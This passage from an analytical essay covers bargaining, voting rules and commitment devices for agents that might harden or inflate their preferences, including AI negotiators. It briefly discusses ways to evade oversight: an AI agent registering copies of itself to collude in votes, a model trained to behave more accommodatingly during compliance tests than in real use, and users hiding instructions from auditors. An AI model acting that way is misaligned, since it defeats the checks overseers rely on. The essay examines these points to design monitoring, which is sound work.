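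Rich voters can also buy more influence. To prevent this, Posner and Stephanopoulos proposed a version that gives everyone the same number of credits to spread over several decisions. The credits are worthless elsewhere, so agents give up nothing by using them and can again gain by concentrating them on some decisions. Suppose Ada and Ben each have 100 credits and can buy fractions of a vote. If they bought votes in proportion to their original values, Ada would buy 8.1, 4.9 and 3.2 votes on the site, the director and the name, and Ben would buy 1.5, 6.2 and 7.7. But if Ada knows that Ben hardly wants the site, she can buy 5, 8 and 3 instead and win both the site and the director. Equal credits fix the sum of the squares, just as rescaling to a common variance does.

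Georgescu and colleagues consider collusion the most worrying weakness of quadratic voting, whether or not voters get a fixed number of credits. One person pays 36 credits for six votes, but three people who buy two votes each pay only 12 in total. An AI agent could get the same saving alone if it could register copies of itself as separate voters.

### Payments and real changes

Payments for harm deter real changes in preference as well as lies. If Ada really came to value the director at 5, she would honestly report 5 and pay 4 for a post worth 3 by her original preferences. If she foresees this, she has no reason to change. She also can't gain by letting Ben see the change in the hope that he gives way, because his best report is the honest one whatever she wants.

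But the payments do nothing about preferences that an agent already has, whether from training, natural selection or an earlier bargain. If Ada already values the director at 5, she gets it, and the total measured by original preferences falls from 14 to 13, a loss that the rule cannot detect.

Side deals can also bring back the gain from stronger preferences. Ben pays 5 for the director and the name because they would have been worth 5 to Ada. He could offer her 1 to report that she doesn't want either, and both would be better off. The more she wants them, the more that report is worth to him, so she again has a reason to want them more.

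### Sharing costs in proportion to benefits

Dur and Roelfsema found that regions appoint delegates who are too keen on public spending if the regions share all the costs, and too reluctant to spend if they share too little of them. At some level of cost sharing in between, regions should want delegates whose preferences match their own.

To find that point, suppose two identical regions each build a local project of size *g*. A region values its own project at *λ*·*b*(*g*) and its neighbour's at *κ* times as much, where *b* rises ever more slowly and *κ* runs from 0 (no spillover) to 1 (both projects matter equally). Each unit costs *C*. One more unit of a project is worth *λ*·*b*′(*g*) to the region that builds it and *κ*·*λ*·*b*′(*g*) to the other, so the best size is where

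(1 + *κ*)·*λ*·*b*′(*g*) = *C*.

At that size, the extra unit is worth *C*/(1 + *κ*) to the region that builds it and *κC*/(1 + *κ*) to its neighbour. If each region pays exactly its own part, neither wants either project to be larger or smaller. Suppose a fraction *s* of the cost goes through a common budget that the regions fund equally. The neighbour then pays *s*/2 of the cost, which must equal *κ*/(1 + *κ*). So

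*s* = 2*κ*/(1 + *κ*).

This is Dur and Roelfsema's result. The regions should share nothing if there are no spillovers, half if *κ* is 1/3, and everything if both care equally about each project. The next table shows the delegates' taste for spending as a percentage of their voters' taste, assuming that *κ* is 1/3 and that benefits grow with the logarithm of spending.

| Share of cost in the common budget | Delegates' taste | Spending, compared with the ideal | Each region's loss, as a share of ideal spending |
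|---|---|---|---|
| All | 125% | 125% | 2.7% |
| Half | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| None | 83% | 83% | 1.6% |
| No joint decision | – | 75% | 3.8% |

The right share makes the voters choose honest delegates and also removes the conflict that would drive a race. Both regions now have the same favourite plan, so neither could gain from inflation, concentration or hardening.

Dur and Roelfsema show that a subsidy can have the same effect for costs that can't go through a common budget. If *κ* is 1/3 and a region bears the whole cost of its own project, a subsidy of half that cost, which both regions fund equally, leaves the neighbour paying a quarter. The subsidy changes which delegates the voters want to send, but not what a given pair of delegates would decide, because it cancels out when they add up their utilities.

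The European Union already requires national governments to match its grants for regional projects. Dur and Roelfsema also cite DelRossi and Inman's finding that American legislators asked for less when their districts had to pay part of the cost. Payments that compensate for local burdens are rarer, perhaps because the burdens are hard to measure.

The formula requires the regions to agree on *κ* and assumes they are identical. If one region cares more about public projects than the other, its proper share of the cost depends on how much more it cares, so it would have a reason to understate its preferences to pay less. Dur and Roelfsema expect regions that differ to try to manipulate the financing rule itself.

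### How many must agree

The size of the required majority also affects which delegates are worth sending. In Harstad (2010), *Strategic delegation and voting rules*, a delegate biased toward the status quo may negotiate better, but an enthusiastic one is more likely to be included in the majority coalition.

*Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad 2008), a working-paper version, describes the full mechanism. In the model, many districts, each represented by a delegate, decide on a joint project and on payments between them. The coalition consists of the delegates who value the project most, because they need the least compensation. It taxes everybody else as heavily as the rules allow and shares the proceeds among its members. Inside the coalition, a delegate who values the project at \$1 less pays \$1 less, so a district wants a reluctant delegate as long as he still gets into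 the coalition.

The value of joining the winning coalition depends on the size of the majority required. Suppose there are 100 districts, and the coalition takes \$1 from each outsider and splits the money equally. If 51 districts must agree, each member gets \$0.96, so members end up \$1.96 better off than outsiders. If 90 must agree, the difference falls to \$1.11. Under unanimity no district can be left out, so only bargaining power matters. Harstad finds that all districts send more reluctant delegates as the required majority grows.

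If districts always sent delegates who shared their preferences, unanimity would be the best rule, because smaller coalitions ignore the costs to outsiders and approve too many projects. But when districts strategically send delegates who are more reluctant than they are, unanimity approves too few. With the right majority requirement, these two errors cancel and the right projects go ahead, although districts still gain by sending more reluctant delegates.

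The right majority requirement also varies by issue. For example, it is smaller when districts differ more and larger when the majority can tax outsiders more heavily. Harstad thinks the model may explain why the EU's Council, which usually needs unanimity or a large majority, seems more attached to the status quo than the European Parliament. But Council ministers are national politicians first, and their voters may have chosen them for other reasons.

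### Counting original preferences

A rule could also ignore strategic changes instead of making them unprofitable. In the comments under *Abadarian Trades*, Shlomi argues for bargaining with a modified agent as though it still had its original utility function, and with an agent created by another agent as though it had its creator's. If this works, it stops inflation, concentration and hardening, because no change Ada makes to her preferences can affect the decision.

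Ada may still be able to reject the result, and if she has really hardened, she will. For such cases, Udell recommends accepting every fair offer, and accepting an unfair one with a probability just low enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. The AI agent that rewrote itself to refuse less than \$80 out of \$100 leaves the other agent at most \$20. If an equal split is fair, the other agent should accept the \$20 with a probability slightly below 50/80, or 62.5%. The rewritten agent then gets slightly under \$50 on average, so it gains nothing from the rewrite.

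The policy is expensive if it fails to deter agents from rewriting their preferences. More than a third of deals with the rewritten agent collapse, and the flexible agent averages \$12.50. The policy also requires knowing what would have been fair under the original preferences. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether an agent that believed whatever others claimed to want could still be exploited, and Shlomi agreed that such an agent needs some independent idea of their utility functions.

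Kokotajlo was mainly thinking of AIs that could read each other's entire histories and those of their predecessors, perhaps because logs kept leaking from the institutions running them. Shlomi expected existing bargaining theory to work well there if the agents tried to cooperate. That expectation may be too optimistic for today's language models, because even a complete training log would not contain an original utility function. Shlomi also suggested using money as an approximation when everything at stake has a price. This could work for bargaining over a used chair, but probably not for bargaining between two nations with different values.

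It is also unclear how far back to look. A company that wants a stubborn negotiator can train one from the start, so that its first preferences are already stubborn. Treating the negotiator as having the company's preferences solves that problem, unless the managers are also delegates, chosen by the owners for their toughness.

### Honest changes of mind

People's preferences also change for reasons unrelated to winning. New information is easy to handle. If Ada learns that her candidate for director is brilliant, her original utility function may already imply that she should want him more, and the rule can apply that function to the new facts. It is harder to deal with a change of taste, such as Ada may have if she comes to care more about who directs the firm after years of running it.

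Suppose Ada's value for the post rises from 3 to 5, while Ben's is 4. If the change is honest and the rule ignores it, Ben gets the post and the partners lose 1. If the change is strategic and the rule accepts it, Ada gets the post and they lose 1 by their original preferences. One possible test is whether she would have changed even if she had known that it couldn't affect the decision. This works for clear cases, but motives are often mixed, and preferences that spread through selection have no motive.

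A rule that can't distinguish sincere changes in preference from strategic ones has to treat them alike. If it sometimes counts changes like Ada's, people will sometimes gain from strategic changes, unless those changes have drawbacks of their own. If it never counts them, people are held to preferences they no longer have. Payments for harm have an advantage here over inspecting anyone's past. If Ada has sincerely come to value the post at 5, she will gladly pay 4 for it. If she still values it at 3 and is only considering a strategic change, she can see that she would be paying more than the post is worth to her.

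### Building the changes into the rule

Another proposal is for the designer to make the changes on the agents' behalf. The designer works out how agents would modify their utility functions under the current rule, applies the rule to those modified functions, and adopts the resulting decision. The agents can then keep their original preferences.

This resembles the revelation principle in economics. If agents who know only their own preferences reach some outcome by acting strategically, another procedure can reach the same outcome when they report their preferences truthfully. The procedure carries out the strategy each agent would have chosen. An agent gains nothing by lying, because that would only make the procedure carry out a different strategy, and the agent would have chosen that strategy if it were better.

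In the example of two regions that share the cost of roads with no spillovers, a region with taste *m* sends a delegate with taste 2*m*, whatever the other does. The new rule would instead double each reported taste. An honest region then gets 2*m* of road, which is what it wants when its neighbour pays half. It has no reason to send a delegate with taste 2*m*, because it would get 4*m*, more than it wants even at half price. But both regions still build twice as much road as they should. The new rule can't recover this loss, because it makes the same decision the race would have produced. It does save the delegates' fees, and if the agents would otherwise have modified themselves, it spares them the later losses from value drift. In cases like Sobel's market allocations, where the distorted outcome is already efficient, these savings are all there is to recover.

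The proposal can fail if each agent's best change depends on what the others want. In the earlier model of two people dividing a pie of uncertain size, walking away is worth nothing to either person, but both end up with a bottom line of 1/4 and earn 0.1875 on average. Suppose a rule calculates these bottom lines for them. If Ada changes herself so that walking away is worth 0.2 to her, the rule raises her bottom line to 0.4 and lowers Ben's to 0.2. By her original preferences she now earns 0.2 on average, so she still has a reason to change. The revelation principle avoids this because what the procedure does for Ben depends only on what Ben reports.

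Some races also have no single result for a rule to build in. In a game of Chicken, either agent might give in, or both might randomise. A rule that copied the randomising would have to make a quarter of all deals fail.

The revelation principle is more useful for choosing a new rule than for fixing an old one. Honest agents can reach any outcome that strategic ones would, so a designer can simply choose the best rule among those that reward honesty. For roads without spillovers, that rule makes each region pay for its own roads. Each region then wants exactly *m*, which eliminates the whole loss.

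## Can agents commit themselves not to race?

If no outside body sets the rule, agents can stop a race only by binding themselves. In the advertising example, Ada and Ben both do better if neither doubles the intensity of their preferences, so they could promise each other not to. But a promise alone changes none of the payoffs. Doubling still saves Ada 5/36 minus the added loss *k* if Ben keeps his word, and 7/36 minus *k* if he breaks it. When *k* is small, she doubles either way.

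A promise starts to work once an agent would lose something by breaking it, such as a deposit or a good reputation. Suppose *k* is 0.05. If Ada would forfeit more than about 0.09 by breaking her promise, she keeps it as long as she expects Ben to keep his. Above about 0.14, she keeps it whatever he does. But she shouldn't bind herself alone, because Ben would then double and she would lose 0.44, compared with 0.30 in a full race.

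### The rush to commit first

When partners can harden, each is tempted to commit to hardening rather than to holding back. In the earlier game of Chicken, a partner who hardens alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Both get 3 if neither hardens, and nothing if both do. Each therefore wants to harden first and let the other see it.

Being first is worth 3 more than being second, and the partners may waste part of that on speed. Suppose each partner's chance of being first is proportional to what it spends. As in the contest over a divisible prize, each then spends a quarter of the 3, or 0.75. Each gets 2.5 from the deal on average, which leaves 1.75 after the spending. That is less than the 2 each would expect if they hardened at random without trying to be first.

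Rushing to commit can also leave partners with incompatible commitments. Suppose both partners rush, and with probability *p* neither hears of the other's commitment in time. Each then expects a payoff of 2.5(1 − *p*). A partner who waits while the other rushes gets 1, so rushing is better whenever *p* is below 60%. At *p* = 50%, both rush and each expects only 1.25.

Software that can read other software doesn't automatically avoid such collisions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes two people whose AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. Each person values their own favourite slot at 3, the other's favourite at 1, a third slot at 1, and no meeting at 0. Each may expect the other to send an assistant that insists on its owner's favourite slot but gives way to one that can't budge. The best reply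 to that assistant is one that can't budge, and if both people reason this way, the meeting never takes place. The assistants can read each other's code, but each person has to choose an assistant before seeing which one the other will send.

### Keeping one's preferences if the other does too

Ada can avoid binding herself alone by committing to keep her original preferences only if Ben keeps his. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite a program that Preston McAfee described in 1984 for the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the doubling race, such a program would keep the original intensity against an exact copy of itself and double it against anything else. The table shows Ada's loss if Ben runs this program and *k* is 0.05.

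| Ada's program | What happens | Ada's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The same conditional program | Neither doubles | 0.25 |
| Always double | Both double | 0.30 |
| Never double | Only Ben doubles | 0.44 |

Ada and Ben each do best by matching the other's program, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. The program is also safe to try. If Ben always doubles, Ada's program doubles too, and she loses no more than she would have in the race anyway. However, the program recognises only exact copies, so if Ben wrote one with the same purpose but slightly different wording, the two would race.

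Conditional restraint can also spread through a population. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes animals that contest a resource worth 2, where losing a fight costs 4. "Hawks" always fight and "doves" never do. An "own-cooperator" fights both but shares with its own kind. In a population of own-cooperators, each gets 1 per meeting, while a hawk among them gets −1 and a dove gets 0. The strategy can also get started, because an own-cooperator does as well as a hawk against hawks and doves, and better against its own kind. But a hawk that could pass for an own-cooperator would get the full 2.

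In Chicken, the same kind of program is riskier. Suppose Ada's program stays flexible with a copy of itself and hardens against anything else. If Ben runs it too, each gets 3 and neither gains by switching. But if Ben's program always hardens, Ada gets 0, while giving in would have got her 1. If she doubts that Ben will match her, she may prefer a program that gives in to stubborn ones. But expecting the other side to give in is what tempted both people to send stubborn assistants.

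Conditional commitments also leave open which deal the agents should make. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point to folk theorems, by which, roughly, players who can make such commitments can reach any feasible result in equilibrium, as long as each gets at least what they could guarantee alone. Ada and Ben can each guarantee 1 by staying flexible, so programs that always give Ada her favourite deal can also be an equilibrium. Each partner also has a reason to claim that they would have won without an agreement, whatever they believe, because this helps them ask for more.

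### When checks are imperfect or one side moves first

Suppose Ben's program notices a secret doubling only with probability *v*. If it notices, it doubles too and Ada gains nothing. If it doesn't, she saves 5/36. She incurs *k* in both cases, so she stays honest if

(1 − *v*) · 5/36 ≤ *k*.

When *k* is 0.05, Ben has to catch at least 64% of attempts. He has to catch 93% when *k* is 0.01, and all of them when *k* is zero. The easier it is to strengthen a preference, the better the checks must be. A fine for those who get caught can make up for weak checks. With *k* at 0.01, a fine of 0.12 lowers the required detection rate from 93% to about 50%.

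False alarms do less damage here. If each program wrongly detects cheating 5% of the time and *k* is 0.05, the average loss of two honest partners rises only from 0.25 to about 0.255.

In the doubling race, Ada can safely publish her conditional program before Ben chooses his, because his best response is to copy it. He would copy it in Chicken too, and each would get 3, but Ada could get 4 by moving first and simply hardening. In Chicken, then, her selfish reason to offer the conditional deal lasts only while she is unsure of moving first.

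### Repairing a clash

Agents that can't prevent hardening might still limit the damage. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents play that leaves none of them worse off, however the original game would have gone. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties who would otherwise go to war over territory could tell their delegates to accept a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

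DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements by adding a renegotiation step to programs. Each program has a default, which is what it would have done without this step. It first checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If so, it works out the outcome the two defaults would produce together. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs name the same better one, they move to it. Otherwise they carry out their defaults. In the scheduling example, two stubborn assistants with this step could meet in the third slot, and each owner would get 1 instead of 0.

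DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding the renegotiation step never makes an owner worse off by the owner's own expectations, provided the owner is certain that nobody will punish willingness to renegotiate, for example by treating it as weakness. This condition requires any program that doesn't end up renegotiating to treat the version with the step exactly as it would have treated the default.

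The programs still have to name the same improvement, which could restart the argument over who gets more. To avoid this, each program can name a set of outcomes it would accept, and can make that set depend on the other agent's program. A shared rule then picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Ada's set might include her favourite deal and outcomes that are worse for her, as long as these give Ben no more than his worst efficient deal does. Ben then has no reason to block her favourite in the hope of getting one of the others.

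Programs of this kind guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. For Ada and Ben, that payoff is 1, the value each places on the other's favourite deal. If both have hardened, they could each get this payoff by agreeing to take the compromise with probability one third. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that, under some beliefs, players get no more than this minimum.

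The proof assumes that programs read each other's code perfectly and that players know each other's payoffs and choose their programs at the same time. Players must also be certain that nobody will respond to a larger set by making them worse off, and they must prefer the larger set when they expect to do equally well with a smaller one. A race to commit is likely to involve imperfect reading of code and one side moving first, both of which DiGiovanni and colleagues leave to later work.

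### Does a softer landing encourage hardening?

The guarantee compares results with and without renegotiation for the same defaults. But agents may choose tougher defaults if they know that a clash will harm them less. Suppose each partner in Chicken gets *s* when both harden, and the other payoffs stay the same. If *s* is below 1, hardening and staying flexible have the same expected payoff when each partner hardens with probability 1/(2 − *s*). In the table, both partners behave alike.

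| What each gets after a clash | How often each hardens | Average result for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.67 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 100% | 3 |

If renegotiation gives each partner only the guaranteed minimum of 1, giving in is no better than a clash, so both may as well harden. Each then gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have expected without renegotiation. Renegotiation leaves them better off only if it gives each more than 2. If it gives them the full compromise, hardening does no harm, but they have even more reason to harden. None of this contradicts the theorem, which takes each player's beliefs about the others as given.

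Renegotiation also helps agents that have modified their own preferences much less than it helps stubborn delegates whose owners still have their original preferences. Suppose Ada and Ben each now value only their own favourite deal. The worst efficient deal for each is still the other's favourite, but it is now worth 0 to them, so the guarantee is worth 0 too. Both would still gain from a coin toss between the two favourites, but the theorem doesn't ensure that they would agree to a coin toss.

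Sauerberg and Oesterheld try to make conflict less harmful without changing how anyone plays. In their scheme, players commit to real actions for each possible outcome of a "token game", then play that game, for example by writing "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. In one version of Chicken, these actions and some payments turn every payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5, so the crash improves from −9 to −2 and the winner still gets 5. This is possible because one player has an action that would give the other 8, but would never choose it without the agreement. All the gaps between payoffs halve, so the players should dare as often as before.

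Ada and Ben's game has no improvement of this kind, even if they can pay each other. Their compromise already gives the highest possible total, so its payoffs of 3 must stay the same. A straight-line change that kept 3 at 3 and raised the 0 from a clash would also lower the 4.

An outsider could help if the partners can convert what they get into money. The partners would always carry out the compromise, worth 6 in total, then divide the money so that each ended with what their tokens would have brought in the original game. The outsider would get the rest, which is 6 if both tokens said "harden", 1 if only one did, and nothing if neither did. If each partner hardens half the time, the outsider's share is worth 2 on average. The partners sell the right to it in advance for 2 and split the proceeds, so each expects 3 instead of 2. They still harden half the time in the token game, but this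 no longer makes real deals fail.

The sale has to come before the partners commit to how they will play, because otherwise they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. There may also be several possible improvements to argue over. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made improvements more common but tended to make it harder to agree on one.

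### Giving threats a harmless target

Some agents get their way by threatening damage as well as by refusing deals. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests that an agent add a "meaningless" goal to its utility function in the hope that threats will target that goal instead of what it originally cared about.

Suppose Ben demands something worth 2 to Ada and threatens damage to her factory worth 10. She gives in nine times out of ten, and the tenth time he carries out the threat, so her average loss is 2.8. Now suppose she comes to care as much about a painted stone as about that damage, and Ben threatens to smash the stone instead. If both otherwise behave as before, Ben gains as much as he did, but Ada's average loss by her original preferences is only 1.8, because the stone has no value by those preferences.

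Surrogate goals therefore leave the incentive to make threats unchanged and only make the resulting conflict less harmful. Ada still gives up real things, now to protect a stone. The new goal also has to be sincere, because if she secretly kept her old preferences, she would never give in to threats against the stone, and Ben would go back to threatening the factory.

The stone's attractiveness as a target is hard to get right when people know different things. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who knows better than the target how much carrying out each threat would harm the threatener, for example by damaging their reputation. Ben threatens the factory if the stone is too unattractive, but if the stone is too attractive, people who would never have threatened the factory may start threatening the stone. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate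 goals* lists private information as one of two key obstacles.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

An agent that knows it can harden first has little reason to agree to a ban on hardening, but it might agree if it doesn't yet know who would be first. Suppose Ada thinks she would be first with probability *p*. Racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to her, and a ban is worth 3, so she prefers the ban if *p* is below 2/3. If both partners put their own chance of being first at 70%, neither will agree to the ban, even though their actual chances can't add up to more than 100%.

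Lukas Gloor discusses a more ambitious version in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk. He imagines two brothers sharing a pizza, one of whom is hungrier and likes pizza more. If they had made a deal before knowing which brother that would be, they would have given him the larger share. In what Gloor calls an "updateless compromise", they divide the pizza that way now, even if they never made the deal.

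This deal could start a race of its own. If the hungrier brother gets more, each gains by skipping lunch, or by saying he did. To avoid this, the brothers could base their shares on differences neither can influence, or on preferences they recorded on the day of the agreement.

Gloor is sceptical for other reasons. People may not follow through once they learn they are on the losing side. He also doubts that there is a true original position, because most people already have a rough idea of whether such a deal would favour them. Someone who signs because they expect to win can't assume people with worse prospects will sign too.

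Agents who reason alike might not need an agreement, because Ada's restraint would be evidence that Ben will hold back too. Oesterheld (2017) makes this argument about similar dilemmas in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. The clearest case is a pair of artificial agents with identical source code, an example Treutlein (2023) uses in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. When agents are less similar, small differences can break the link between their choices. Oesterheld expects the argument to matter little on Earth, where agents usually have better evidence about one another.

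Tomasik argues for institutions that make it easier for rivals to compromise. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to remove most of them to reduce suffering. The two groups race to control the first artificial general intelligence. Each group values victory at 100 and defeat at 0. Their chances are even, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each. A compromise that spared the large animals and kept some of every species, but prevented much of the suffering, might be worth 60 to each. Tomasik suggests encouraging such deals through moral tolerance, democracy, trade and global governance.

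But Tomasik expects the terms to reflect each side's chance of winning a fight. A group that expects to grow stronger then has a reason to wait, and he says he wouldn't settle early for too little. Both groups also have a reason to look stronger or tougher before they negotiate. An institution that divides things according to power could therefore prevent the fight and still reward the race.

Tomasik also points out that some agents gain nothing from compromise. If an agent values something at the square of the resources devoted to it, half the resources produce only a quarter of the value, so the agent would rather toss a coin for all the resources than split them. A fully hardened agent is in much the same position, which is a good reason to set up such institutions before anyone hardens.

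### What an agreement about AI would have to monitor

AI developers could agree not to train their models to be tougher than their users want, and users could agree not to instruct them to be. Because nobody can yet read a language model's preferences directly, the parties would need rules about conduct that others can check. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises of this kind, such as a promise not to take a certain action. Courts can enforce such promises, and breaking one can damage the promiser's reputation.

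Parties to an agreement between developers could check compliance by running test negotiations in which the testers set the payoffs and know which deals an agent should accept. Suppose a model rejects 10% of acceptable deals when the agreement begins, and its hardened successor rejects 20%. If testers run 100 negotiations and flag any model that rejects 16 or more deals, they will catch the successor about 87% of the time and wrongly flag an unchanged model about 4% of the time. They would also need to compare the tests with real negotiations, in case the developer had trained the model to be more accommodating during tests, and confirm that the tested model is the one in use, perhaps by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights.

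Such tests would miss any instructions users add afterwards. A user could tell a model that passed to refuse anything below \$80 out of \$100, then delete the instruction before an inspection. The parties would need tamper-proof logs of instructions and a record of any other programs that bargain for the same user. They would also need to know who decides what happens if talks fail, since the nations in Segendorff's model gained a stronger threat by letting their negotiators decide this.

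Few users would let their rivals read these logs, so an independent auditor would probably have to read them. Users can easily change their agents' instructions, so the auditor must either catch nearly every breach or impose large fines. If the auditor reads one log in ten, after the deals are done, the fine must be more than ten times what the user gained from the breach to deter it.
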